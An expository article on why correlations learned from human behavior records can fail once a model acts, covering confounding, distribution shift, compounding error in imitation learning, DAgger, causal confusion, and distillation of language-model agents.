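# When an AI acts on correlations learned from human behavior, do those correlations still hold?

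## What changes when a model trained on human records starts to act

Someone who counts umbrellas from an upstairs window can usually tell whether the street is wet, because rain both wets the street and leads people to carry umbrellas. But if the city handed out umbrellas on a dry morning, the street would stay dry. The number of umbrellas is evidence of a wet street only while people decide for themselves when to carry one.

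A model trained on records of human behavior, such as physicians' treatment histories or hours of human driving, learns which situations, actions and outcomes go together. People chose the recorded actions, often for reasons that nobody wrote down. When the model chooses the actions instead, some of the correlations it learned still hold and others fail because of what it does. Researchers in robotics, statistics and economics have studied these failures under different names, though much of the mathematics is the same.

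A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Examples include a physician's prescribing habits and a central bank's rule for setting interest rates. The *demonstrator* is the human or other expert whose recorded behavior a model learns from. The simplest way to turn a demonstrator's records into a policy is *behavior cloning*, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how the learner uses all the recorded pairs of observations and expert actions to fit a mapping from observations to actions. In use, the learner takes the action that the mapping gives for the current observation.

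Unlike behavior cloning, *offline reinforcement learning* needs a measure of success. Each record includes a reward, a number that scores the result of an action, and the algorithm uses the records, without new trials, to look for the policy that will get the most reward in use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as a natural application, since years of treatment histories already exist and nobody wants a half-trained policy to experiment on patients. The method is also harder than cloning because it aims to do better than the physicians. The learned policy therefore has to depart from what they did, and each departure requires an estimate of what would have happened if they had acted differently.

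### Seeing an action and taking it

P(Y | A) is the probability of outcome Y among the cases in which someone observed action A, while P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y when an outside intervention sets A. The do() notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. In a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, do(A) deletes every arrow that points into A and keeps the rest, so A's usual causes no longer affect it. In the umbrella example, P(wet streets | many umbrellas) is high, but P(wet streets | do(many umbrellas)) is just the ordinary frequency of wet streets.

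Rain is a *confounder* in this example, a variable that influences both the action and its apparent outcome. Confounders mislead a learner most when it cannot observe them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where the unobserved confounder is age. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Patients younger than 0.4 recover on treatment 0, but only those younger than 0.4 − Δ recover on treatment 1, where 0 < Δ < 0.4. Treatment 1 is therefore never the better choice.

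Suppose Δ = 0.1. The physicians gave treatment 0 only to the oldest patients, none of whom could recover on either treatment, so its recorded recovery rate is zero. They gave treatment 1 to patients aged 0 to 0.8, and those under 0.3 recovered, so its recorded rate is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. (For any Δ, this rate is 0.5 − 1.25Δ.) Giving the whole population one treatment produces quite different recovery rates.

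| Treatment | Recovery among the patients to whom physicians gave it | Recovery if every patient received it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 30% |

A model that ranked the treatments by their recorded recovery rates would choose the worse one, although those rates are exactly right for patients whose physicians chose the treatment. If the model assigned the treatments at random, the correlation would change sign and recovery would be more common on treatment 0, even if the drugs and the patients' bodies stayed the same.

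Cloning the physicians would not reproduce their results either. Suppose the clone has no access to patients' ages and has learned only that physicians give treatment 1 to 80 percent of patients. It gives treatment 1 to the same share of its own patients, chosen at random. Its recovery rate is 32 percent, while the physicians' is 30 percent. The clone does better here because these physicians matched treatments to patients badly. Bareinboim and colleagues also work through the example with other numbers, where the clone does worse than the physicians.

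Better prediction does not close the gap between the two columns of the table. *Everything Is Prediction*, which otherwise treats prediction as the primitive object of statistics, acknowledges that getting from P(Y | A) to P(Y | do(A)) requires either assumptions that are not themselves predictive or an experimental design that replaces them.

### The factors in a recorded history

Most records of human behavior cover more than one decision. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions: a starting state s₀, an action a₀, the state s₁ that follows, the next action, and so on. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product. For a human who makes two decisions it is

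P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂) = P(s₀) × π_human(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_human(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁)

and a longer trajectory adds one policy term and one response term for each further decision. P(s₀) is the chance that an episode starts in that state. The terms in π_human are the human's policy, the chance of each action in each state. The remaining terms are the environment's response, the chance of each next state given the present state and the action.

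When a model acts in place of a human, π_model replaces π_human. Formally, that is the only direct change, and in some environments this holds in practice. For example, a car at a given speed on a given patch of ice skids the same way whether a human or a model turned the wheel.

The other factors stay fixed only if the mechanisms behind them don't depend on who acts or by what rule. Bareinboim and colleagues assume this in their definition of a policy intervention, which replaces the equation that generates the action and keeps every other equation. The assumption is safe for ice but more doubtful for people, who can respond to the rule behind an action as well as to the action itself. The starting states must also come from the same population, so the patients who visit the clinic after the model is introduced must resemble those who visited before.

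Even if every mechanism stays intact, the recorded frequencies can give the wrong probabilities for how the environment will respond to an AI's actions. They are correct if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the human's choice and what happened next, a condition statisticians call "no unmeasured confounder". In an inventory example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop manager checks the stock each day and decides whether to reorder. An unrecorded factor, representing human error, affects both the order and the next day's stock, which violates the condition. In the records, when the store is empty and the manager doesn't order, it is full the next day 10 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when an automated agent finds the store empty and decides not to order.

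The numbers are artificial, but the reason for the jump is general. In this model the manager leaves an empty store empty only on days when the unrecorded factor is absent, so the manager's inaction indicates that the factor is absent. The agent's inaction is unrelated to the factor, which is present on 90 percent of days. The equation for the stock is the same in both cases, but the action occurs on a different mix of days.

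The problem also cannot be detected from the records alone. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment of this type, another generates the same recorded transitions and average rewards but responds differently when an agent intervenes. Someone with any number of years of the manager's records still needs an outside assumption or an actual trial to tell which of the two environments the shop is.

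The data must also cover the situations the model will face and the actions it might take. The *support* of a dataset is the set of situations and actions that occur in it with positive probability. Outside the support there are no recorded frequencies to carry over, so a learner can only extrapolate. This problem is separate from confounding, and it arises when a demonstrator follows a strict rule, which leaves very little evidence about the alternatives. If the physicians' records in the clinic example had included each patient's age, age would no longer be a hidden confounder. But every patient over 0.8 received treatment 0 and every patient under 0.8 received treatment 1, so the records would still cover only one of the two treatments at each age.

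### Four things that acting can change

A model's actions can change which situations it encounters. Even if the environment responds to actions as it did before, each state depends on earlier actions, so a new policy leads to a new mix of states. For example, a model trained to imitate human drivers that steers slightly too far to the right soon faces a view of the road edge that few careful drivers recorded.

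When a model starts to act, it can also break the link between an action and the hidden reasons for it. When an experienced nurse phones a doctor at night, the call is a sign that something about the patient worried the nurse, but a call that a model makes on a fixed schedule reflects only the schedule. The clinic and the shop are both examples of this broken link.

People may behave differently once a model is acting on them or around them. For example, pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may start to step out in front of them. The environment's response to an action depends partly on people's habits, so when those habits change, the response changes too, though the change of policy was supposed to leave it alone. Economists met this problem with the Phillips curve, a correlation between inflation and unemployment that governments hoped to exploit.

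Finally, the next model's training data may change. Once a model acts, new trajectories come from π_model instead of π_human, and developers may well train its successor on them. For example, if a music service stops playing jazz to a listener, it collects no more evidence about whether that listener likes jazz.

One deployment can easily trigger all four, but they need different remedies. *On-policy data*, which is gathered while the learner's own policy chooses the actions, will cover the new situations. It also removes the influence of the demonstrator's hidden reasons, since the demonstrator no longer chooses the actions. It helps much less with people who adapt, because they may adapt again as soon as the developers change the policy based on that data.

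### Covariate shift, concept shift and shifts that a model causes

Machine-learning researchers use *distribution shift* for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y | x) stays the same, where x is the model's input and y is the output it should predict. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), the relation of output to input.

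*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with systems that recommend news. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of users changes, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate ones away. Concept shift occurs when a given reader's interests change. Exposure to a fake news story makes people more inclined to believe it, and presumably more interested in it, so the same reader now clicks on different things.

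In both cases the recommender helped to cause the shift. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS) for distribution shift that results from the learning system's own outputs or actions. They contrast this with a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The predictor doesn't cause the snow, so that shift is not auto-induced. ADS can also be desirable. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions makes its own predictions false whenever a driver brakes in time, and preventing those collisions is its purpose.

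The arrival of new situations is covariate shift in a fairly pure form. Concept shift is harder to pin down, because whether P(y | x) has changed depends on what x includes. Medical risk models show why. Such a model typically predicts an outcome Y from a patient's characteristics X and leaves out the treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, point out that the prediction is then an average over whatever treatments physicians were giving at the time. In symbols, with a sum over the possible treatments a,

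P(Y | X) = Σ π_human(a | X) × P(Y | X, do(a))

provided that the physicians' choices did not depend on anything outside X that also affects the outcome. Suppose that 80 percent of some group of patients survive with treatment and 50 percent without it, and that physicians treat nine in ten. The model learns a survival rate of 77 percent. If the hospital then uses the model to reserve treatment for other patients, survival in this group falls to 50 percent. The treatment works as well as it ever did, so P(Y | X, do(a)) has not moved. P(Y | X) has, because the old treatment policy was part of it all along.

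The usual check on a trained model does not catch any of this. Developers train the model on some of the records and measure its accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same people following the same policy, so a correlation that depends on that policy holds in both. De Haan and colleagues make this point about models that imitate people. For example, a model that has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on can predict human driving in the held-out records with excellent accuracy and fail only when it drives the car itself.

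### Correlations that are useful without being causal

A model can sometimes act on a correlation without knowing what causes it. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker considering a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether the dance causes rain, but the second only needs to predict whether it will rain.

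Their argument has a short mathematical form. Let u be the payoff, which depends on the action A and the outcome Y. The effect on the payoff of changing the action splits into two terms:

du/dA = ∂u/∂A + (∂u/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂A)

The term ∂u/∂A is the value of the action at a given level of Y, and calculating it requires only a prediction of Y. The other term contains ∂Y/∂A, the causal effect of the action on the outcome. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so its causal term is zero and any accurate predictor of rain is enough. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so its value depends entirely on the causal term. Many real decisions depend on both terms.

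Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements in a sample of 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Patients take months to benefit from the operation, so it is futile for someone who will die within the year. The researchers used patients' earlier insurance claims to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24 percent died in that period, compared with 4.2 percent of all patients. For this purpose, it does not matter whether anything in the claims causes death. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may cause some of them. This keeps the action's effect on the outcome small, which is largely why the prediction can be used for the decision.

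The estimated benefit of reallocating operations is less well supported than the rest of the exercise. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated giving the operations to eligible patients who had not had one, and used the same model to estimate these patients' risk of death. But the model had learned from people who did have the operation. If physicians had steered some of the others away from surgery because of frailty that insurance claims didn't record, the model would underestimate their risk. So even if the risk score is a good guide to which planned operations to reconsider, it may be less reliable for choosing who should have them instead.

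Whether a correlation is reliable depends on what changes. The umbrella count is a good guide for a person deciding whether to wear boots, because boots affect neither the rain nor the umbrellas. It stops being a good guide as soon as a city gives umbrellas away. It might also fail, more slowly, if a city only published a daily forecast based on the count, and enough people came to check the forecast instead of the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

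## Small errors that lead an imitator away from human examples

Once a cloned driving policy has drifted towards the edge of the road, where its training data is thin, a second error is more likely than the first was, and it takes the car to a view that is stranger still. Roboticists call this *compounding error*. It can happen to a model that has learned nothing false. The relation between view and steering angle may be correct everywhere that humans drove and simply untested elsewhere. (An imitator that relies on side effects of the demonstrator's actions, an error called causal confusion, has a further problem.)

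*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrates the effect in two video games. In the first, a human steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and the researchers trained a simple controller on the recorded images and steering. The controller kept falling off the track, and adding more of the human's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about how to recover from the controller's mistakes. In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed stuck there, because it had no example of what to do in that position.

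### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε_t at step t, and these probabilities average ε. Until its first mistake the imitator is on the demonstrator's path, where ε describes it correctly. After that, ε says nothing about it, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε_t, and at most T steps remain, so

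extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × T = Tε × T = T²ε

For an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10. Someone who tested the model only on recorded states would expect 0.1 mistakes per run. Doubling the length of the task doubles that estimate to 0.2 but raises the bound to 40.

Some tasks come fairly close to this bound. Suppose a model has to write the same binary digit 100 times by copying the last digit written, and miscopies with probability 0.001. If it always sees the correct previous digit, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average. If it sees its own output, one slip makes every later digit wrong until another slip flips them back. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen that covers this case:

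expected mistakes = T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε

This gives about 4.7 mistakes, nearly 50 times as many as the test on correct digits suggests.

Many tasks are more forgiving, because a competent driver who finds the car near the edge can steer back within seconds. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. To bound the imitator's cost, Ross and colleagues imagine runs in which the imitator controls the first few steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the two would act differently at that step, and then it adds at most u. After T such moves the imitator controls the whole run, so

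extra cost ≤ u × T × ε′

where ε′ is the imitator's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. With ε′ = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.1 × u. If a mistake costs the equivalent of three bad steps, the extra cost is at most 0.3, compared with 10 before. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound is 10 again.

The linear bound therefore holds only if the task allows recovery and the imitator has learned how to recover. A human could have steered the kart back from most of the places the controller took it, but the controller couldn't, because its error rate was low only on the human's laps. No amount of testing on those laps would have revealed ε′.

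### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to make ε′ small. It works as follows.

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task and record the states that it reaches. In early rounds the demonstrator can take control on a random fraction β of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations.
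3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each recorded state.
4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 while reducing β towards zero, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the racing game, each round was about one lap. After 15 rounds of DAgger the kart never fell off the track, while an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's still had about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the model read words letter by letter and used its guess at the previous letter as a clue. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. The previous guess was only a small part of the model's input, so a mistake could change the next input only slightly.

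DAgger's guarantee is the linear bound plus a constant, with ε′ replaced by the lowest error that any single available policy could achieve on all the collected states. More rounds won't help if the model is too simple to represent both ordinary driving and recovery. The demonstrator must also be available throughout training, and a half-trained policy must be allowed to take control, which is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a road or a hospital ward.

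### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning is often better than the T² bound suggests. They analyzed whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because they produce the same run until they first disagree, so demonstrations alone are enough to estimate it. The extra cost is at most R × ρ, where R is the largest possible total cost of a run. In the example above, ρ is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 and R is 100, so the bound is again 10.

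The older analysis let ρ grow in proportion to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues proved that it need not grow if the clone is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the demonstrator's action and is standard for language models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. T enters only through R. If a run can cost at most one point, for failing the task, then the length of the task doesn't matter. If every step can cost a point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the available policies, no method that consults the demonstrator during training can improve on this in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and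 an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between clone and demonstrator.

The result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Nearly all modern models meet the last condition, but records of human behavior are less likely to meet the other two. People vary, and Foster and colleagues proved that when demonstrators act partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow as T² if performance is scored at every step. A person who acts on something the records omit may also be following a policy the learner cannot represent. Foster and colleagues think that DAgger's practical benefits are probably real and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

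### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements makes sense for words or button presses but little sense for a steering angle. An imitator whose angle is off by a hundredth of a degree at every step disagrees with the demonstrator at every step, so ρ is 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors in this setting can grow exponentially, even in tasks that look forgiving. They assumed that the physical system is smooth and stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The demonstrator is smooth and deterministic too. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and its policy must be "simple": a smooth function of the current state, plus perhaps some random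 noise that is the same in every state. Under these assumptions there are tasks where

error in use ≥ constant × 1.05^T × (best achievable error on the demonstrator's states)

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

Errors can grow rapidly even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two possible versions of the system, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections stabilize their own version but would push the other further off course at every step. The demonstrations contain too little information for the learner to tell which version it is in. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate either demonstrator poorly. So the learner has to react to deviations, and it may react in the way that amplifies them.

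The result covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a simple policy, including offline reinforcement learning, which has a separate tendency to overestimate the value of untried actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the system is unstable to begin with, exponentially growing errors can defeat any kind of policy. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't show how often real robots encounter such conditions. Plain cloning works when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

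Two practices that roboticists already used turn out to limit these errors. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out without checking the system's state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a stable system, chunking keeps the policy's error when it runs within a constant factor of its error on the demonstrations, provided the policy would be stable in the system as the learner models it. While the policy isn't reacting, the effects of its last error have time to shrink because the system is stable. The chunks can be fairly short, but the policy has to carry them out in full, because predicting several actions and using only the first doesn't give this protection.

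Chunking greatly improved success in a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool. Such arms are usually stabilized by a low-level controller that holds the hand at the commanded position. In a simulated running task without that stability, chunking was disastrous.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The data then shows how the expert recovers from small disturbances. This requires an expert who can recover and a reasonably smooth system. In the running task, noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected them all before training and didn't need to observe the learner's failures. When the noise was large, recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy. *Policy-Calibrated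 DAgger* (2026) refines the idea by matching the noise to the learned policy's errors, so that the extra data covers situations the policy is likely to reach.

### Language-model agents

A language model working as an agent repeatedly reads the history so far, writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command to run, and receives the result. Everything it writes becomes part of its next input, so a mistake changes both the files it is working on and the text it will read. Developers often train such agents by cloning complete runs of a stronger model instead of a human's. This makes DAgger much more practical, because developers can run the stronger model to get the action it would take in any state. The stronger model also receives the same history as the agent being trained, so hidden reasons for its actions should matter less than they do in human records.

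In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far student models drift from the expert they were trained to imitate. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and the students had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers picked ten software bugs at random and generated 50 runs for each model. They used an embedding model to turn the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar numbers. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to groups of ten runs and calculated the Fréchet distance between the student's groups and the expert's. This distance increases as the averages or spreads of two distributions move apart.

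The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between groups of the expert's own runs stayed very low. The measure can't distinguish a mistake from an equally good route to the same fix, and ten runs are few for estimating a distribution in 4,096 dimensions. But compounding errors would produce this kind of growth over a run.

In *on-policy expert corrections*, the remedy Lauffer and colleagues propose, the student starts a run and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the student failed for 29 turns to find the bug before the expert took over and found and fixed it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, removed those with long repetitive loops, and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

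Lauffer and colleagues tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2 percent at the start and 36.0 percent after training on 3,000 additional complete expert runs. When trained instead on 2,000 complete runs and 961 corrections, almost the same number of examples, it solved 40.0 percent. With 961 of each, it solved 39.0 percent. They reported a relative gain over ordinary cloning of 13 percent for this model and 14 percent for the smaller one.

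When they also trained the larger student on its own turns from the same successful runs, it solved only 31.8 percent, barely more than at the start. The student's states were useful as places to learn what the expert would do, and imitating the student's own behavior in them cancelled the benefit. (For the smaller student this made no difference.)

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The student learns from the teacher's choice of action at every turn, including those where the student acts. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table gives the share of issues solved on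 SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 that the researchers could not run.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's complete runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the smaller student, DAgger leads cloning by about 20 issues out of 466. Covariate shift can't fully explain this lead. On-policy distillation also trains the student on states it reached itself, with the teacher scoring each word, but it does less well than DAgger. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students' early runs, which go wrong before they reach any state worth learning from. DAgger avoids the problem by letting the teacher take many of the early turns.

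A more direct test compared the smaller student's choices with the teacher's in states the student reached on its own, which is close to measuring ε′. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every option the same probability. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. So beyond some point, further training on the teacher's runs made the student a worse imitator in the states it reached itself.

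The teacher's help costs money, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines how much of it is necessary. If the teacher finishes every run, its own actions lead it to states that the student would seldom reach, and most of its later turns are spent there. The researchers therefore stopped it after a few turns. On HotpotQA, a test that requires searching for facts and combining them, the gains levelled off after two or three teacher turns. These short continuations beat the best result from cloning complete runs, with a teacher cost 20 percent lower on HotpotQA and 83 percent lower on a set of command-line tasks. One turn can be too few, because a single action may not show the student how to recover. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated world, five turns worked better than one.

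## Imitators that rely on side effects of human actions

Some imitators fail in situations that the demonstrator recorded many times, because they have learned to predict the demonstrator's actions from the effects of those actions. One example is the driving model that brakes when the dashboard's brake light is on. De Haan and colleagues compare it with a model that learns from the same recordings with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well.

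A model that brakes whenever the brake indicator light is on can score very well on recordings of human driving. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when there is a hazard ahead. From one frame to the next, a hazard appears with probability 1 percent if there was none and clears with probability 10 percent if there was one. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The model then disagrees with the driver only when a hazard has just appeared or just cleared, so it is right in 98.2 percent of frames. A model that relied on the view of the road and misjudged 3 percent of frames would score worse. In use, though, the light comes on only if the model brakes, and the model brakes only if the light is on, so it never brakes.

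De Haan and colleagues named this failure causal misidentification, though most later papers take the term *causal confusion* from their title.

### How the past links an action to its side effects

Let Xᵗ be the variables that the imitator observes at time t, and Aᵗ the demonstrator's action. Some of the variables influence the action. The rest are *nuisance variables*, which don't. Both kinds depend on the previous state and action, Zᵗ = (Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹). In the car, the graph contains these two paths:

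Zᵗ → pedestrian in the road → braking

Zᵗ → brake light

A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, so the driver brakes now. The driver also braked a moment ago, which is why the brake light is on. The past is therefore a confounder that makes the light and the braking correlate, even though the light doesn't influence the driver.

When the imitator drives, the past actions in Zᵗ are its own, and the light no longer tracks the pedestrian. Held-out recordings can't reveal this, because the human's actions produced Zᵗ in those too. De Haan and colleagues define the imitator's target as P(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)), the probability that the demonstrator would take a given action if someone set the observed variables by hand. If a passenger rewired the light to stay on, an attentive human would drive as before. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get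 all such probabilities right only if it has the correct graph.

### More information and worse performance

A telltale sign of this problem is that an imitator does worse when it receives more information. To produce this effect, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the imitator's input in five tasks. MountainCar involves rocking an underpowered car up a hill, and Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but with random noise in place of the previous action or with the original game images, which lacked the symbol. The demonstrators were also trained programs.

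All the imitators reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those that did not receive the previous action as input approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that received the previous action predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but played worse.

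This can happen even when nobody plants the misleading variable. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a result from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). In that work, models learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from an overhead view, and one version also received the car's recent path. Lower perplexity means better prediction of held-out demonstrations.

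| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The model without history predicted less accurately but drove 86 percent farther. The collision counts vary so much that they are weak evidence by themselves, but the model without history did better on all three driving measures. Wang and colleagues reported that history hurt cloning but expected it to be useful for planning or reinforcement learning. They did not test why it hurt, so the causal explanation is de Haan and colleagues' reading of the result.

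### A policy for every possible set of causes

If the imitator could find out which variables the demonstrator responds to, it could ignore the rest. With n variables, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. De Haan and colleagues represent a graph as a list G of n ones and zeros and train a single network to act as the policy for all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

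The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, so a zero in G sets the corresponding variable to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a variable that was masked from one that was already zero. Each training example has a randomly chosen G, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the remaining variables.

The next step is to find the right G. In the version that uses trials, the search starts with all graphs equally likely. It draws a graph, runs the corresponding policy on the task once and records the total reward. A linear regression on all the attempts so far then gives each variable a weight, which is high if the policies that used that variable earned more. The search draws later graphs with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w is the list of weights, so graphs that use helpful variables become more likely. For n variables,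 this requires estimating n weights instead of testing all 2ⁿ graphs, which for 30 variables would be more than a billion. The method assumes that each variable contributes separately, so it could favor the wrong graphs when two variables are useful only together.

The other version runs a mixture of the candidate policies to collect states, selects the states where the candidates disagree most, and asks the demonstrator what to do there. It then chooses the graph whose policy best matches the demonstrator's answers.

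On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trials were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance, while expert queries recovered part of it. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Both versions of the search need much less help than DAgger because they only choose among policies the network has already learned.

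De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to check whether statistics could identify the causes of the demonstrator's action without trials or an expert. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about that action, and the nuisance variable, the previous action, carried 0.654. The standard test measures how much information each variable adds once the past is known. The causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance variable added 0.027, so all three would have failed the test. The laws of motion determine the car's present state from its past state and action, so the present state adds almost nothing.

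The search also requires that each input variable represent one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together by rotating them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 in the search by trials and from −140 to −165 in the search by queries. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. The search by trials then closed the remaining gap in Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it in Enduro. The search by queries didn't work on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert predicts the score imperfectly. Someone who has only the recordings, with no safe way to run trials and no expert to ask, can't use either version.

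### Stopped cars and copied actions

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a form of causal confusion they call the *inertia problem*, described in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their imitators drove in a realistic simulator and received a camera image and the car's speed, which a model needs to choose whether to accelerate or brake. But stationary cars in the recordings, for example at a red light, nearly always stay still in the next frame. The imitators learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some stopped and never started again.

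As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the part of the network that processes images to estimate the car's speed as well. This encourages it to pick up visual cues, such as free space ahead or a changing traffic light, so that the model depends less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. Some cars still stalled, and the researchers say the method is not a final solution.

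Removing the speedometer wouldn't be enough, because an imitator can also infer what the car has been doing from two successive camera frames. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver who waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. An imitator that always repeats the driver's previous action gets every frame right except the one when the light changes, but on the road it would wait forever. They expect this *copycat problem* wherever the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can infer the previous action from its input.

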